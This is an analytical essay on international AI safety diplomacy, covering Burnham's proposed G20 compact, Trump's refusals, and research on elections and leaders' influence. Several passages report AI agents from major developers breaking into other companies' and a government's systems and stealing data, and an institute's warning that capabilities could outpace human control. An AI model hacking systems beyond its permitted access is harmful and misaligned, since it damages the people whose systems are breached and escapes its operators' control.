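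Macron's difficulties began when he dissolved the National Assembly in June 2024 and his alliance came second in the election that followed. In December his prime minister, Michel Barnier, became the first since 1962 to lose a confidence vote, and Barnier's successor survived several such votes in the weeks around the Paris summit. French presidents normally run foreign policy themselves, so Macron could host the summit without his prime minister's help, and he didn't need parliament to announce private investment. He had already preferred investment to safety when he had far more support in parliament, so his weakness doesn't explain that preference, though it may have made hosting the summit and announcing investment the most attractive options he had left.

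The summit's delay probably did more damage than the dissolution. Sunak had announced that France would hold it in 2024, but it took place in February 2025, three weeks after Trump returned to office. If France had held it in 2024, Biden would still have been president, and the United States might well have signed.

Trump's losses in the midterm elections are harder to interpret, because the winners may be more willing than he is to regulate AI. According to Stanton, the Democrats will have 56 Senate seats and 259 or 260 House seats from January 2027. Truthout's *Post-Midterm Poll Finds That Two-Thirds of Americans Disapprove of Trump* reported a Reuters/Ipsos poll, taken after the election, in which 52 percent of respondents said the Democrats should focus on regulating AI and 19 percent said they should not. Putnam's first view assumes a leader who wants an agreement and a legislature that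 may refuse it, but here the legislature may be keener than the leader.

In the numerical model used earlier, a leader with an ideal point of 1 and no rewards would sign nothing stricter than 2. Raising the domestic groups' limit from 6 to 8 would not change the range of possible deals, because the leader's limit would still be lower. Congress could try to act without Trump, but he can veto its bills. To override him, the Democrats would need about 30 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. They would also need 11 Republican senators to approve a treaty, and only Trump could submit one. The midterms could still change his mind if he concluded from the results that refusing would hurt his party.

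### Research on elections and agreements

Political scientists have studied election timing more thoroughly in fields other than AI. *International negotiations in the shadow of national elections* compares the conditions that the International Monetary Fund attached to its loans. Governments that negotiated in the six months before a democratic election got less stringent demands for labour-market reform, all else being equal, and the demands grew stricter the further away the election was. These governments could argue that harsh terms would make them lose the election. A leader facing an election might get a milder AI agreement in the same way.

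Elections also affect when countries commit to agreements. Cazals and Sauquet (2013), in *When does cooperation win and why?*, studied how long countries took to ratify 48 environmental agreements between 1976 and 1999. They argue that leaders have an incentive to delay costly ratification until after an election. Leaders of developing countries may prefer to ratify before one, because their countries often pay less to take part and may gain indirect benefits. On this reasoning, leaders have no need to delay signing an AI declaration, because it imposes almost no burden at any point in the electoral cycle. Electoral timing should matter only once agreements require licences, inspections or limits on training.

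The prospect of a new government also affects how other countries negotiate. *International Negotiations in the Shadow of Elections* (Melnick and Smith, 2022) presents a formal model in which governments can renegotiate an agreement later and leaders face domestic rivals. Because the election decides who will control policy afterwards, it changes how leaders bargain now and what they will accept. A foreign government can also influence the election by what it offers beforehand. Xi, for example, could help Trump's party with soybean purchases before the 2028 presidential election. A government that wants strict limits on AI might instead offer Trump little and wait for his successor, though it would risk the delay proving dangerous.

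Leaders can also design agreements to help their own re-election. The economist Bård Harstad asks why democracies have signed hundreds of environmental treaties when most of them have no sanctions for countries that break them. A strong treaty would bind both the incumbent and the challenger, and with no treaty neither would act, so in both cases voters would have no reason to choose between them on this issue. With a weak treaty, the election decides whether the country complies, so an incumbent who would comply can tell voters who care about the environment that the treaty depends on his or her re-election. The AI declarations are weak enough for this, but Sunak hardly campaigned on Bletchley in 2024 and Labour was not threatening to abandon it, so the theory doesn't describe his case well.

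Term limits remove the incentive to please voters, and three of the six leaders in the table were subject to one. *Democratic Peace and Electoral Accountability* (2014), by Paola Conconi, Nicolas Sahuguet and Maurizio Zanardi, uses data on conflicts between states from 1816 to 2001. Pairs of democracies were generally less likely to fight than other pairs, but not when their leaders faced binding term limits. The finding concerns war, and it would be a stretch to apply the size of the effect to AI, but it suggests that leaders who can't stand again follow their own preferences more closely. Biden could use that freedom in his last weeks to reach the Lima understanding, and Trump could use it either to sign a serious agreement with Xi or to refuse any agreement.

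### Windows

Even a popular leader with years left in office can't get other governments to negotiate about something they aren't worried about. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon tried to explain why governments suddenly take up some subjects after ignoring them for years. He drew on 247 interviews about health and transport policy in Washington, conducted over four years.

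Kingdon thought that three processes run more or less independently. People come to recognise a problem, often because of a disaster or a worrying statistic. Specialists work out proposals, sometimes years before anybody wants them. Politics changes through elections, new officials and shifts in public mood. A window is a limited period in which a recognised problem, a worked-out proposal and favourable politics coincide. Someone still has to connect the three, and Kingdon called such people policy entrepreneurs. Windows close when attention moves on, officials believe they have dealt with the problem, key people leave or it turns out that nobody has a workable proposal.

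The account fits 2023 well. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, showed politicians what the technology could do. In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and in May leading researchers and company heads signed the statement on extinction that Sunak later quoted. A pause was too costly for most governments to consider, but testing by a public institute and a scientific report modelled on climate assessments were inexpensive and familiar. The politics were also easy because few organised groups had taken a position. By the Paris summit, no catastrophe had happened, several countries had safety institutes and could feel they had responded, and governments were more worried about falling behind.

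By late 2026 AI was already involved in security breaches. OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their own agents had broken into other companies' systems, which meant the companies had failed to control them. Attackers were also using AI deliberately. Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that AI had apparently assisted an attack that forced services at Britain's work and pensions ministry offline the week before. He said that there had been more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Better testing by developers might prevent breaches by their own agents, but deliberate attacks also require stronger defences and action against criminals.

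Burnham also cited a letter from the AI Security Institute, which said that companies' growing use of AI to build their next models had brought self-improvement without human involvement "a lot closer in recent months". The institute also warned, while stressing its uncertainty, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. Burnham said it was "unbelievable" how quickly the issue had grown in importance since he took office in July.

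Proposals are better developed than in 2023, because governments now have testing institutes with several years' experience and companies have published safety frameworks. But the institute's letter also said that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they would be adequate for much more capable systems. Governments could agree to verify that developers apply certain safeguards and still not know whether the safeguards work. In Kingdon's terms, this is the least developed part of the proposal, and it needs scientific research that more public alarm won't produce.

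In the United States, voters are concerned and the new Congress favours action, but the president mostly doesn't. In Britain, Burnham risks little by disagreeing with Trump, since Ipsos found that 74 percent of British adults had an unfavourable view of Trump and 12 percent a favourable one.

### Whether leaders open windows or use them

Leaders seem to have had most influence over which proposal they attached to a problem that others had already brought to public attention. They mostly react to the problem itself, as Sunak did to concern about AI's dangers in 2023 and Burnham did to the attacks of 2026. Every government faced the same events in 2023, but only Sunak's responded by calling a global summit on frontier risks. The European Commission was busy with its AI law, Biden with an executive order and Kishida with the G7.

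Leaders can also open or close a policy window by taking office. Kingdon regarded a change of administration as one of the most important political events. Trump's inauguration in January 2025, for example, created an opportunity for people who wanted fewer rules, though the technology had changed little since the month before.

Some political opportunities arise on a schedule, through budgets and expiring laws at home and through summits and rotating chairs abroad. Sunak turned an unexpected opportunity into a regular one by persuading other countries to host further summits, although Macron and Modi then used those summits for other purposes. Burnham already has a scheduled opportunity, since Britain was due to chair the G20 whoever was prime minister.

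Kingdon's account is a weak basis for predictions about 2027 because observers usually identify a window after a policy has passed through it, and when nothing happens they can always say the window was closed. It is fairer to name the conditions in advance. For a G20 agreement, these would include continued public concern about AI incidents, a text specific enough to verify and an American government that prefers signing to refusing.

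Timing makes all three uncertain. Burnham wants leaders to reach the agreement at a summit in November 2027, though he has acknowledged that the world can't wait that long to act. Governments may lose interest if the attacks subside before then, and some may act alone if the attacks get much worse. By the summit, Trump will have about fourteen months left in office, and the candidates to succeed him will already be campaigning.

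## Seeking agreement when a major leader refuses: Burnham's G20 proposal

Andy Burnham wants the G20's leaders to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety when he hosts them on 27 and 28 November 2027. The G20 works by consensus, and Trump has rejected international control of AI in two speeches since September. Burnham therefore needs either a text that Trump can accept or a way to reach a worthwhile agreement without him. Britain has published principles but no draft, so Trump has rejected only the general idea, and it is not yet known how he would respond to a specific text.

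### How the proposal took shape

Burnham came to AI late. Shortly before he took office in July 2026, Manthorpe reported in *Andy Burnham’s AI Question* that Burnham and his team did not see AI as a priority in itself. Burnham has since admitted that he needed persuading to give AI its own cabinet minister, according to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico analysis. When he told MPs that the issue's rapid rise had surprised him, colleagues who knew more about technology were scornful in their WhatsApp chats. Barker (2026), in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, thought Burnham's timetable could still shift dramatically, judging by his first four months.

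In his first speech to the UN General Assembly, on 22 September, Burnham said that "Britain is back", according to the official text, *PM speech at UNGA* (2026). Hits Radio reported that he offered Britain as an "honest broker" that would work towards "a single set of global principles and standards" for frontier AI. His model was the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis, in which small working groups settled principles for each country to implement, ABC Color reported in *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU* (2026). Gordon Brown, the last British prime minister to chair the G20, built much of his legacy on that effort. Burnham also hoped to get companies to accept rules on transparency and access, a task that the Associated Press article *British PM says warnings about AI must be heeded* described as even harder than persuading governments.

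He became more specific on 30 November, when he gave evidence to the Liaison Committee, which consists mainly of the chairs of the House of Commons' select committees. The Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026) lists four "guardrails" on which he wants urgent international agreement:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
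- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, built for science and medicine and kept away from bad actors.

The same day, Burnham published the AI Security Institute's (2026) warning to him, a four-page letter dated 29 November. He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. Politico's analysis suggests that departments disagree, and the committee should help him settle their arguments.

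The guardrails differ in how easy they are to verify. Outsiders can find out whether a company let independent testers in, and sometimes whether it reported an incident. Nobody can yet confirm that a very capable model will do what people want, as the institute acknowledged in its letter, so the fourth guardrail is mostly an aspiration. A useful compact would therefore depend on reporting and independent checks, but Burnham has not yet said who would do the checks or what would happen to a company that refused.

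### What Burnham can use, and who controls it

Burnham inherits a summit that American, Chinese and Indian leaders already attend, whereas Sunak had to create his own. Once Burnham takes over the chair in December, after the Miami summit, his officials can set the agenda and write the first draft. On 1 September a White House official said that the American government would press G20 members not to set up new bodies to oversee AI, as Stan reported in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (2026). The Miami summit will take place on 14 and 15 December at a resort owned by Trump's family, according to WLRN's *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (2026). If the leaders agree there that the G20 needs no new AI bodies, American negotiators will be able to cite that agreement against Britain for the next year.

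Burnham's most distinctive resource is the AI Security Institute. In April 2026, after the institute's tests showed that Anthropic's Claude Mythos could exploit security weaknesses, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said that many countries were "extremely interested" in learning from the institute. She planned to work with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). Burnham has now offered the institute's expertise to other governments. Few of them can test frontier models themselves, so the offer is useful to them, and governments that rely on British tests will probably find it easier to accept British standards.

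But the institute needs models to test, and most of the important ones are American. By 9 September Burnham was answering questions in Parliament about a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks"*. Later that month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until American authorities had tested them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed this from Politico, along with a senior American official's explanation that "they're American companies" and that the policy applied to every new frontier model. The request delays access rather than banning it, but Burnham can't promise other governments early warning about a model if Trump's officials decide when Britain sees it.

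Close relations with the United States help Burnham get a hearing but also make him cautious. On the day of his UN speech, he was due to announce a partnership between the two countries' defence departments on AI and autonomous systems, according to The Business Times' *UK's Burnham to announce new AI defence partnership with US*. That same week, someone familiar with the government's thinking told Politico, in an analysis carried by the Armenian site Mitk, that the government worried about alienating the White House by signing formal agreements at this stage. This worry is probably another reason Britain stayed out of the Norwegian and Finnish declaration.

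Burnham can also talk to the companies directly. He spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on 28 November and planned to speak to Sam Altman of OpenAI. Amodei had proposed laws that month with testing, audits and independent evaluators, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. Trump will find it harder to argue that the compact would ruin American companies if their chief executives are asking for something similar. However, Burnham has little power to compel the companies, because OpenAI and Anthropic are based in California and even Google DeepMind belongs to an American company. Parliament could set conditions for selling AI services in Britain, and officials have already threatened developers with a transparency law, but a company could respond by releasing its best models in Britain later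 or not at all.

### Inducement, socialisation and coercion

Stedman's article on civil wars describes three strategies outsiders can use to manage a spoiler. Inducement means giving the spoiler something it wants. Socialisation means setting standards of acceptable behaviour and persuading the spoiler to accept them, backed by regular rewards and penalties. Coercion means using threats and punishment. It includes what Stedman called the "departing train" strategy, in which outsiders make it clear that the process will go ahead whether or not the spoiler joins.

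Stedman thought the choice should depend on what the spoiler wants. A limited spoiler has particular demands that others may be able to meet. A total spoiler wants complete power, so concessions are wasted. A greedy spoiler asks for more when it expects to lose or risk little, and concessions can encourage it. If Trump mainly objects to foreign authority over American AI, he is closest to a limited spoiler, and inducement is the best place to start. The campaign for the name "super intelligence" is a reason for some caution, because American demands grew within weeks.

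Britain can offer Trump credit for the compact's approach, though it can't offer to buy 200 aircraft, as China could. Burnham could present the compact as other countries applying the approach of Trump's White House Accord to their developers. Britain would lose little except some pride, and the Accord's approach would cover much of what the guardrails on human control and independent checks require. The biggest gap seems to be reporting incidents to governments and the public. Britain could also avoid a fight over the name by borrowing the IMF committee's term, "advanced intelligence technologies".

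Socialisation would aim to change what Trump thinks about the problem. A British prime minister is unlikely to persuade him, but he might listen to the heads of American companies, to his own testers or to Republicans who have seen the polls. Burnham can supply them with evidence. The institute's findings are most persuasive when American experts can repeat them, so cooperation between British and American testers may achieve more than another speech in New York. This takes time, however, and Trump has only about two years left in office.

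Britain can hardly coerce the United States, which it depends on for access to models and for much of its defence. A transparency law would put pressure on companies, and only indirectly on Trump, who might treat it as an attack on American business. The departing train approach, going ahead without the United States, is more realistic, but it requires enough other governments to join.

### Softer wording and recorded dissent

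The simplest response to a leader's refusal is to remove whatever that leader dislikes from the agreement, as Modi did in New Delhi. Burnham could safely drop terms such as "global governance", or a plan for a permanent secretariat, if national regulators did the same work. If he also dropped independent checks, the agreement would be much like Modi's.

Another method is to keep the wording and record who disagrees. Angela Merkel used it at the G20 summit in Hamburg on 7 and 8 July 2017, five weeks after Trump announced that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement on climate change. In the leaders' declaration, the members "take note" of the American decision. It then describes the American position, including an offer to help other countries use fossil fuels "more cleanly and efficiently". The leaders of the other members then state that the Paris Agreement is "irreversible", and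 an annex sets out a detailed action plan on climate and energy.

Merkel preserved a declaration that all the members, including the United States, had approved, with its agreed text on trade, health and development. The other members stated publicly that they were staying in the Paris Agreement, and none of them joined Trump in withdrawing. Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, did suggest after the summit that his parliament might not ratify the agreement, and Turkey did not ratify it until 2021. The hosts of the next two G20 summits, in Buenos Aires and Osaka, used a similar formula. But Merkel could not get Trump to reconsider, and she had to accept the sentence on fossil fuels. Because the declaration needed American consent, Trump's negotiators had a say in how it described their dissent.

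Burnham could copy the formula, but it would achieve less for AI. The Paris Agreement was already in force, with national targets and regular meetings, so the other leaders at Hamburg only had to promise to stay in it. Burnham would be asking leaders to accept new commitments without the United States. Its absence would also matter more, because its companies build most of the leading AI models, whereas it produced only about a seventh of the world's carbon dioxide emissions in 2017.

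Justin Trudeau had a worse experience at the G7 summit in Charlevoix, Quebec, on 8 and 9 June 2018. It opened a week after Trump extended his steel and aluminium tariffs to Canada and the European Union. The leaders nevertheless agreed a joint communiqué, which stated the United States' position on climate separately from the others' and supported "free, fair, and mutually beneficial trade" as a compromise. Trump left early to meet Kim Jong Un in Singapore. At his closing press conference, Trudeau repeated that Canada would retaliate against the tariffs and would not be pushed around. Trump then announced on Twitter that he had told his officials not to endorse the communiqué, and called Trudeau dishonest and weak.

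Trump accepted the text and then withdrew from it, though it had not changed. The other six countries and the EU continued to support it, and some of the work went ahead, including a system for sharing information about foreign interference in democracies, which Canada coordinated. The leaders had also endorsed a short common vision for AI. Trudeau lost the trade compromise, which meant little without the United States, and the appearance of a united G7. Macron, who hosted the next summit at Biarritz in 2019, decided beforehand not to seek the usual long communiqué and published a single page.

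At Hamburg the leaders described a disagreement that everybody knew about, so Trump had no reason to repudiate the text. The trade paragraphs at Charlevoix hid a quarrel that was still going on, and one press conference brought it into the open. A dispute over chips or tariffs, or a triumphant remark about having brought Trump round, could undo Burnham's agreement in the same way in November 2027. Burnham could limit the damage by keeping the compact separate from the general G20 declaration, so that a withdrawal from one would not end the other.

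Trump's second administration may also be less willing to have its dissent recorded. It boycotted the G20 summit in Johannesburg in November 2025 and objected to any declaration issued in the group's name without its consent. South Africa and most of the other members adopted one anyway. Trump then said he would not invite South Africa to the Miami summit.

### Going ahead without the United States

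Burnham could avoid the consensus rule by inviting willing governments to sign the compact as a separate document. Some have already shown interest. In September, leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries called for binding safety measures on advanced AI, though neither China nor the United States endorsed the idea, according to The Journal's *Burnham wants UK to lead on developing AI safety* (2026). Mitk reports that 22 countries backed the Norwegian and Finnish declaration, including Australia, whose prime minister told the UN that OpenAI's agents had hacked a government health website and stolen data.

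Britain's absence from this group weakens Burnham's position. He wants to lead the countries that are most worried about AI, but he, like Trump, whom he is trying to persuade, stayed out of their declaration. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who has represented Britain in UN work on AI, warned in the same analysis that France, Canada and the EU would push Britain aside if they could. Burnham replied that his G20 plan would "bring together" initiatives such as Norway's. That is reasonable while he is still negotiating with Trump, but it will be harder to defend if the talks produce nothing. The former minister Darren Jones suggested that Britain sign and offer to broker an agreement with the United States on how the proposal would apply. This might have annoyed the White House, though probably less than a British attempt to pass the compact over American objections.

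A government that stays out at first may join later. In 2018 Canada and France proposed an international panel on AI, which became the Global Partnership on AI. Trump's first administration held back because it feared the partnership would burden innovation, but joined in May 2020, just before the launch, partly to counter China's influence. Michael Kratsios, who now leads the opposition to global governance of AI, was the White House's chief technology officer when it joined. The partnership could not make rules, which surely made joining easier. Still, the case suggests Burnham should leave the compact open to new members and avoid describing it as a rebuke to those outside.

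Even without Trump, the signatories could usefully share reports of AI incidents, accept each other's test results and require independent checks on any AI system that their public services buy. Together they are large customers, so American companies might comply to keep their business. But these measures would not let them stop a dangerous model during training in California.

### Starting with technical standards

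Britain's first task as chair will be to seek consensus on technical standards for developing advanced AI, according to Enikos. The AI Security Institute is due to publish its proposals before the Miami summit. The proposals could specify, for instance, how to test whether a model can carry out a cyberattack, how much access a tester needs and what an incident report should contain.

Officials and scientists can often agree on standards and tests when their leaders can't agree on the purpose. Bank regulation worked partly this way after 2008. International committees wrote common standards, which had no legal force until each country put them into its own rules. Companies can also adopt a standard without waiting for a government. An American developer that already uses the British tests would lose little if the United States later endorsed them.

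The comparison with 2008 has limits. Regulators had decades of experience with banks, and the crisis had hurt the United States badly enough that its government wanted an agreement. In 2009 the G20 also set up a new body, the Financial Stability Board, the kind of step the White House now opposes for AI. Technical standards are also less neutral than they look, because somebody has to decide how dangerous a model must be before extra safeguards apply. A low threshold would affect many more companies than a high one. If experts pass that decision back to the leaders, Trump can refuse then.

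### How far Trump would have to move

The numerical model, again with invented figures, shows what these methods would have to achieve. Suppose Burnham's minimum strictness is 3, a compact with real reporting duties and independent checks. Suppose also that Trump's ideal strictness (i) is 1, that signing would bring him a reward (b) of 0.5, and that refusing would bring him a reward (r) of 1.5, because his supporters enjoy seeing him reject a "globalist" scheme. The strictest deal he would accept is then 2i + b − r = 1.

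| Situation | i | b | r | Trump's limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Each government enforces the rules at home | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| The same, and Trump shares the credit | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| A bigger reward, with no change of wording | 1 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Trump takes the risks more seriously | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |

Weakening the obligations doesn't help, because Burnham would not accept a strength below 3. Wording that leaves enforcement to each government helps a good deal, since it removes the reward for refusing without making the rules less strict. A modest reward for signing is then enough to secure agreement. Without the new wording, Britain would have to make signing five times as attractive, which it probably lacks the means to do.

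A signature won this way would be fragile, because once Trump had the credit he could drop the compact as easily as he dropped the Charlevoix communiqué. If his ideal moved to 2, he would have his own reason to keep it. Burnham should pursue the wording and the credit first because he controls them, but the compact will be safer if American testers and company heads can also change Trump's view of the danger.

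### Waiting

Burnham could also wait for Trump's successor, who might sign a stricter text than anything available in 2027. But nobody knows who that will be, and Britain will have handed over the G20 chair before the new president takes office. Waiting would also conflict with Burnham's warning to MPs that even November 2027 is too late to start acting.

Burnham can start work before the leaders meet. G20 ministers and officials meet throughout the year, and Britain could begin a trial incident-reporting system with willing governments in the spring, using a form that American companies could fill in voluntarily. The leaders in Manchester would then be endorsing a system that already worked, and the trial could continue even if Trump refused. A finished draft agreement would also be useful if a serious incident changed his mind before the summit, because governments would not have to start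 writing one during a crisis.

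## How much of the outcome is due to the leader

A sceptic could agree that Sunak convened a summit, Macron changed its subject and Trump refused to sign, and still think that other people in their jobs would have done much the same.

On this rival view, a country's policy follows from its resources and fears. American companies build most of the leading models, so almost any president would resist foreign control over them. France had a promising developer and spare electricity, so almost any French president would have courted investors. Britain has expert testers but depends on American models, which gives it a reason to promote safety without offending Washington. Rivalry makes the United States and China reluctant to slow down, though both would like to avoid accidents. Events explain the rest, since ChatGPT put AI on leaders' agendas in 2023 and the security breaches of 2026 put it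 back there. *International Constraints, Political Turnover, and Voting Consistency*, a study of UN voting, examines three outside pressures that might outweigh a change of leadership: a country's security environment, its socialisation by other states and its economic dependence.

This explanation is hard to test because it can fit almost any outcome. If Trump had signed in Paris, someone would have pointed out that a country with the leading companies has an interest in writing the rules. To test the explanation fairly, we have to state beforehand what would count against it. If circumstances decide policy, it should change when they do, and a new leader should make little difference. A change in policy when a new leader takes over and little else has happened would suggest that leaders decide it.

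James Fearon, in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science* (1991), writes that researchers can test a causal claim by comparing actual cases or by arguing about what would have happened in a case that never occurred. No two AI cases differ only in the leader, so both methods are needed here. The political scientist Joseph Nye describes one disciplined way to use the second method in The Strategist's *How much does Trump matter?* He imagined replacing American presidents of a century ago with their most plausible contenders and asked whether the country would still have become a global leader.

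When we imagine a different leader in office, the choice of replacement determines what we measure. Replacing Trump with Kamala Harris in 2025 measures the combined effect of leader and party. Replacing him with Nikki Haley, his last serious rival for the Republican nomination, comes closer to measuring the effect of Trump himself. Neither comparison gives a certain answer. People still disagree about whether Al Gore would have invaded Iraq, as Batten magazine mentions in a note on George W. Bush.

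How much leaders matter probably depends on the situation. Good Authority, a political science site, summarises the scholar Fred Greenstein's view that they make little difference to routine decisions. They also matter little in an obvious emergency, when anybody would do the same thing. They matter most when several responses seem reasonable, which has mostly been the case in AI diplomacy.

### Research on whether leaders matter

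Countries often change leaders because something has gone wrong, so a later change of policy may be due to the crisis rather than the new leader. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying leaders who died in office. They excluded 28 assassinations from the 105 such deaths between 1945 and 2000, because assassinations may reflect political trouble. The other 77 leaders died of illness or in accidents, and 57 of these cases had enough economic data. Jones and Olken compared average growth in the five years before each death with the five years after, leaving out the year of the death.

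Growth goes up and down anyway, so they asked whether it changed more around these deaths than it normally did. Their measure, J, is 1 if leaders have no effect and rises if they do. In simplified form,

J = 1 + Tθ²(1 − ρ) / σ².

Here T is the five years on each side, σ is the usual size of annual swings in growth (about 6 percentage points), θ is the effect of a typical difference in leader quality (one standard deviation), and ρ is how closely successive leaders resemble each other. Jones and Olken found a J of 1.312. If successive leaders are no more alike than chance would make them (ρ = 0), then θ is about 1.5 percentage points of growth a year. That is a large effect, but the evidence for it is not overwhelming, since a result this strong would turn up by chance about 6 percent of the time on one of their tests and 2 percent on the other.

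Economic growth changed markedly after the deaths of 29 autocrats but showed no detectable change after the deaths of 22 democratic leaders. Among the autocrats, the effect was strongest where there were no political parties. Jones and Olken also found that monetary policy changed after leaders died. They found no persuasive evidence of changes in trade or security policy, though they had tariff data for only 16 of the deaths.

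Leaders may still have an effect in democracies even though none was detected. Twenty-two deaths is a small sample, and a democratic leader who dies often leaves office to a deputy from the same party. If the successor wants similar things, a leader can matter a good deal without the handover making a visible difference. For example, if θ were still 1.5 but ρ were 0.8, J would be only 1.06, which is hard to tell from 1.

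An average effect also doesn't show which leaders mattered. *Leader Value Added* (Easterly and Pennings, 2020) estimated individual leaders' contributions to growth and found that few were statistically significant. If many years of growth data were not enough to identify the effect of most leaders, a handful of AI summits can hardly be enough to identify Macron's.

Other researchers have looked at leaders' lives before they took office. *Why Leaders Fight* (Horowitz, Stam and Ellis, 2015) uses data on more than twenty attributes, from military service to childhood and marriage, for every world leader from 1875 to 2004. It concludes that these attributes affect military conflict about as much as domestic institutions or the international system do, and at times more. *How Prior Military Experience Influences the Future Militarized Behavior of Leaders* (Horowitz and Stam, 2014) covers more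 than 2,500 heads of state. Former rebels and leaders who had served in the military without seeing combat were the most likely to start disputes. But countries don't pick leaders at random. A country that expects a war may prefer a soldier, so the leader's background may not be what causes the conflict.

The research closest to AI diplomacy is *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change* (Leeds and Mattes, 2022). It examines changes of leader from 1918 to 2018 and distinguishes between new leaders who relied on the same supporters as their predecessors and those who relied on different ones. Even when the supporters changed, democracies mostly kept their alliances, sanctions and UN General Assembly voting patterns, but changes in trade became more likely in both democracies and autocracies. Smith (2016), in *Leader Turnover, Institutions, and Voting at the UN General Assembly*,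 similarly found that a new leader is most likely to shift a country's votes in countries where the leader answers to a small group.

In *Book Talk* (2023), Mattes applied the argument to the United States, discussing why its foreign policy from Obama through Trump to Biden was steadier than most people assume. Her co-author, Leeds, was more cautious about Trump, saying in Rice University's *New Rice book* that Brexit and some of his changes "may be exceptions".

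This research covers growth, wars, alliances, sanctions, votes and trade, not AI agreements, and nearly all the data predate the first AI summit. A vote in the General Assembly is perhaps the nearest equivalent to endorsing a declaration, because both are public positions that require little of a government. However, Leeds and Mattes attribute the steadiness of democracies partly to rules that constrain new leaders, and few such rules apply to AI. A president who can drop a declaration without anyone's approval is, on that subject, more like the autocrats in Jones and Olken's research. Democratic leaders may therefore matter more for AI declarations than for foreign policy in general, though nobody has tested this inference.

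### Britain from Sunak to Starmer

Keir Starmer's record only partly fits the usual account that Sunak cared about safety and Starmer about growth. In September 2024, two months after he took office, his government signed the Council of Europe's binding convention on AI, which officials had negotiated while Sunak was prime minister. In January 2025 it published the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which put innovation first and scarcely mentioned safety, according to *4 Takeaways from the Paris AI Summit* (Jackson, 2025). Matt Clifford, who had been Sunak's envoy for the Bletchley summit, wrote the plan.

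Starmer then skipped the Paris summit, and Britain refused to sign the summit's statement. A government spokesperson cited concerns about national security and "global governance", Jackson reports, and a minister, Alex Norris, denied that Britain was siding with the United States. In September 2025 Starmer and Trump signed a technology agreement covering AI, nuclear energy and quantum computing.

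Britain's refusal to sign the Paris statement is weak evidence that Starmer cared less about safety than Sunak. Britain complained that the statement didn't address security enough, and Sunak could easily have made the same complaint. The government's denial that it was siding with Washington doesn't prove much either, because it would have denied this even if it were true. Starmer's absence from the summit and his action plan are better evidence that his priorities differed from Sunak's.

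Even so, much of British policy stayed the same. Sunak had also wanted investment and avoided legislation, and Starmer kept the testing institute. Party doesn't explain the change well, since Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the most powerful models, which was more than Sunak had offered. Starmer's government had not introduced a bill by the Paris summit. A successor also has less to gain from a cause that voters associate with the previous prime minister, and by 2025 most governments were worried about falling behind. Sunak might have put growth first too if he had won the 2024 election.

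### The United States from Biden to Trump

The American change was sharper and faster. Biden's government endorsed the Bletchley declaration, created a safety institute and signed the Council of Europe convention, but never sent it to the Senate. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office, and three weeks later his government refused to sign the Paris summit declaration. American companies, chips and military interests were much the same in February 2025 as they had been in December.

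On the day of Trump's inauguration, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones at a much lower price, which could have made any president warier of restrictions. But Republicans had already promised in their July 2024 platform to repeal Biden's AI order, so DeepSeek's model can't have been the original reason for repealing it.

Party is a more serious confounder. A President Haley would probably also have repealed the order, and she might have disliked the Paris statement's language on inclusion, but she seems much less likely to have ordered officials to rename the technology. A President Harris, who had represented the United States at Bletchley, would very likely have signed in Paris. The change of administration therefore seems to have decided whether the United States signed, but Trump himself may be only part of the reason. Like other successors,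 he had a reason to undo his predecessor's work, and his was strong because Biden had defeated him in 2020.

Some US policies hardly changed between Biden and Trump. Both restricted sales of advanced chips to China, though Trump loosened some of the controls, and both agreed with Xi to hold talks on AI. Neither asked Congress to accept an international limit on frontier models. When two presidents who disagree about so much do the same thing, the country's position probably explains it better than who the leader is.

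### Trump in early 2025 and late 2026

Comparing Trump's actions at two points in time keeps the person and the party the same. In early 2025 he was dismantling safety policy. By November 2026 he had signed the accord with AI companies, agreed on an incident channel with Xi and spoken in favour of guardrails.

Incidents and public opinion, the obvious reasons, only partly fit the order of events. His government endorsed the New Delhi declaration in February 2026, and he agreed to AI talks with Xi in May, before OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their agents' break-ins that summer. The declaration's weaker text is enough to explain the endorsement, and the more capable models of that spring may help to explain the talks. The incidents can explain the accord with the companies, which came in September, after polls had shown strong support for stricter rules.

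Trump's opposition to international authority over AI did not weaken, although the same incidents might have persuaded another president to seek common rules. Circumstances apparently changed how much safety language he would accept, but not whom he would accept it from. This comparison also has confounders, since Trump had learned more about AI by late 2026, company heads who had once wanted freedom from rules were asking for some, and Xi was offering him a forum where no other country had a say.

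### Different leaders in autumn 2026

In autumn 2026 every government could see the same break-ins and the same advances in AI. Norway and Finland led a call for binding rules. Burnham offered to broker an agreement through the G20, Xi spoke of human control and wider access, and Trump rejected global regulation.

National interests also explain these four countries' positions well. Norway and Finland have no frontier developers to protect, Britain needs access to American models, and the United States has the most to lose from foreign limits. Someone who knew only these facts, and not who led each country, could have roughly ranked the four by their support for international AI agreements.

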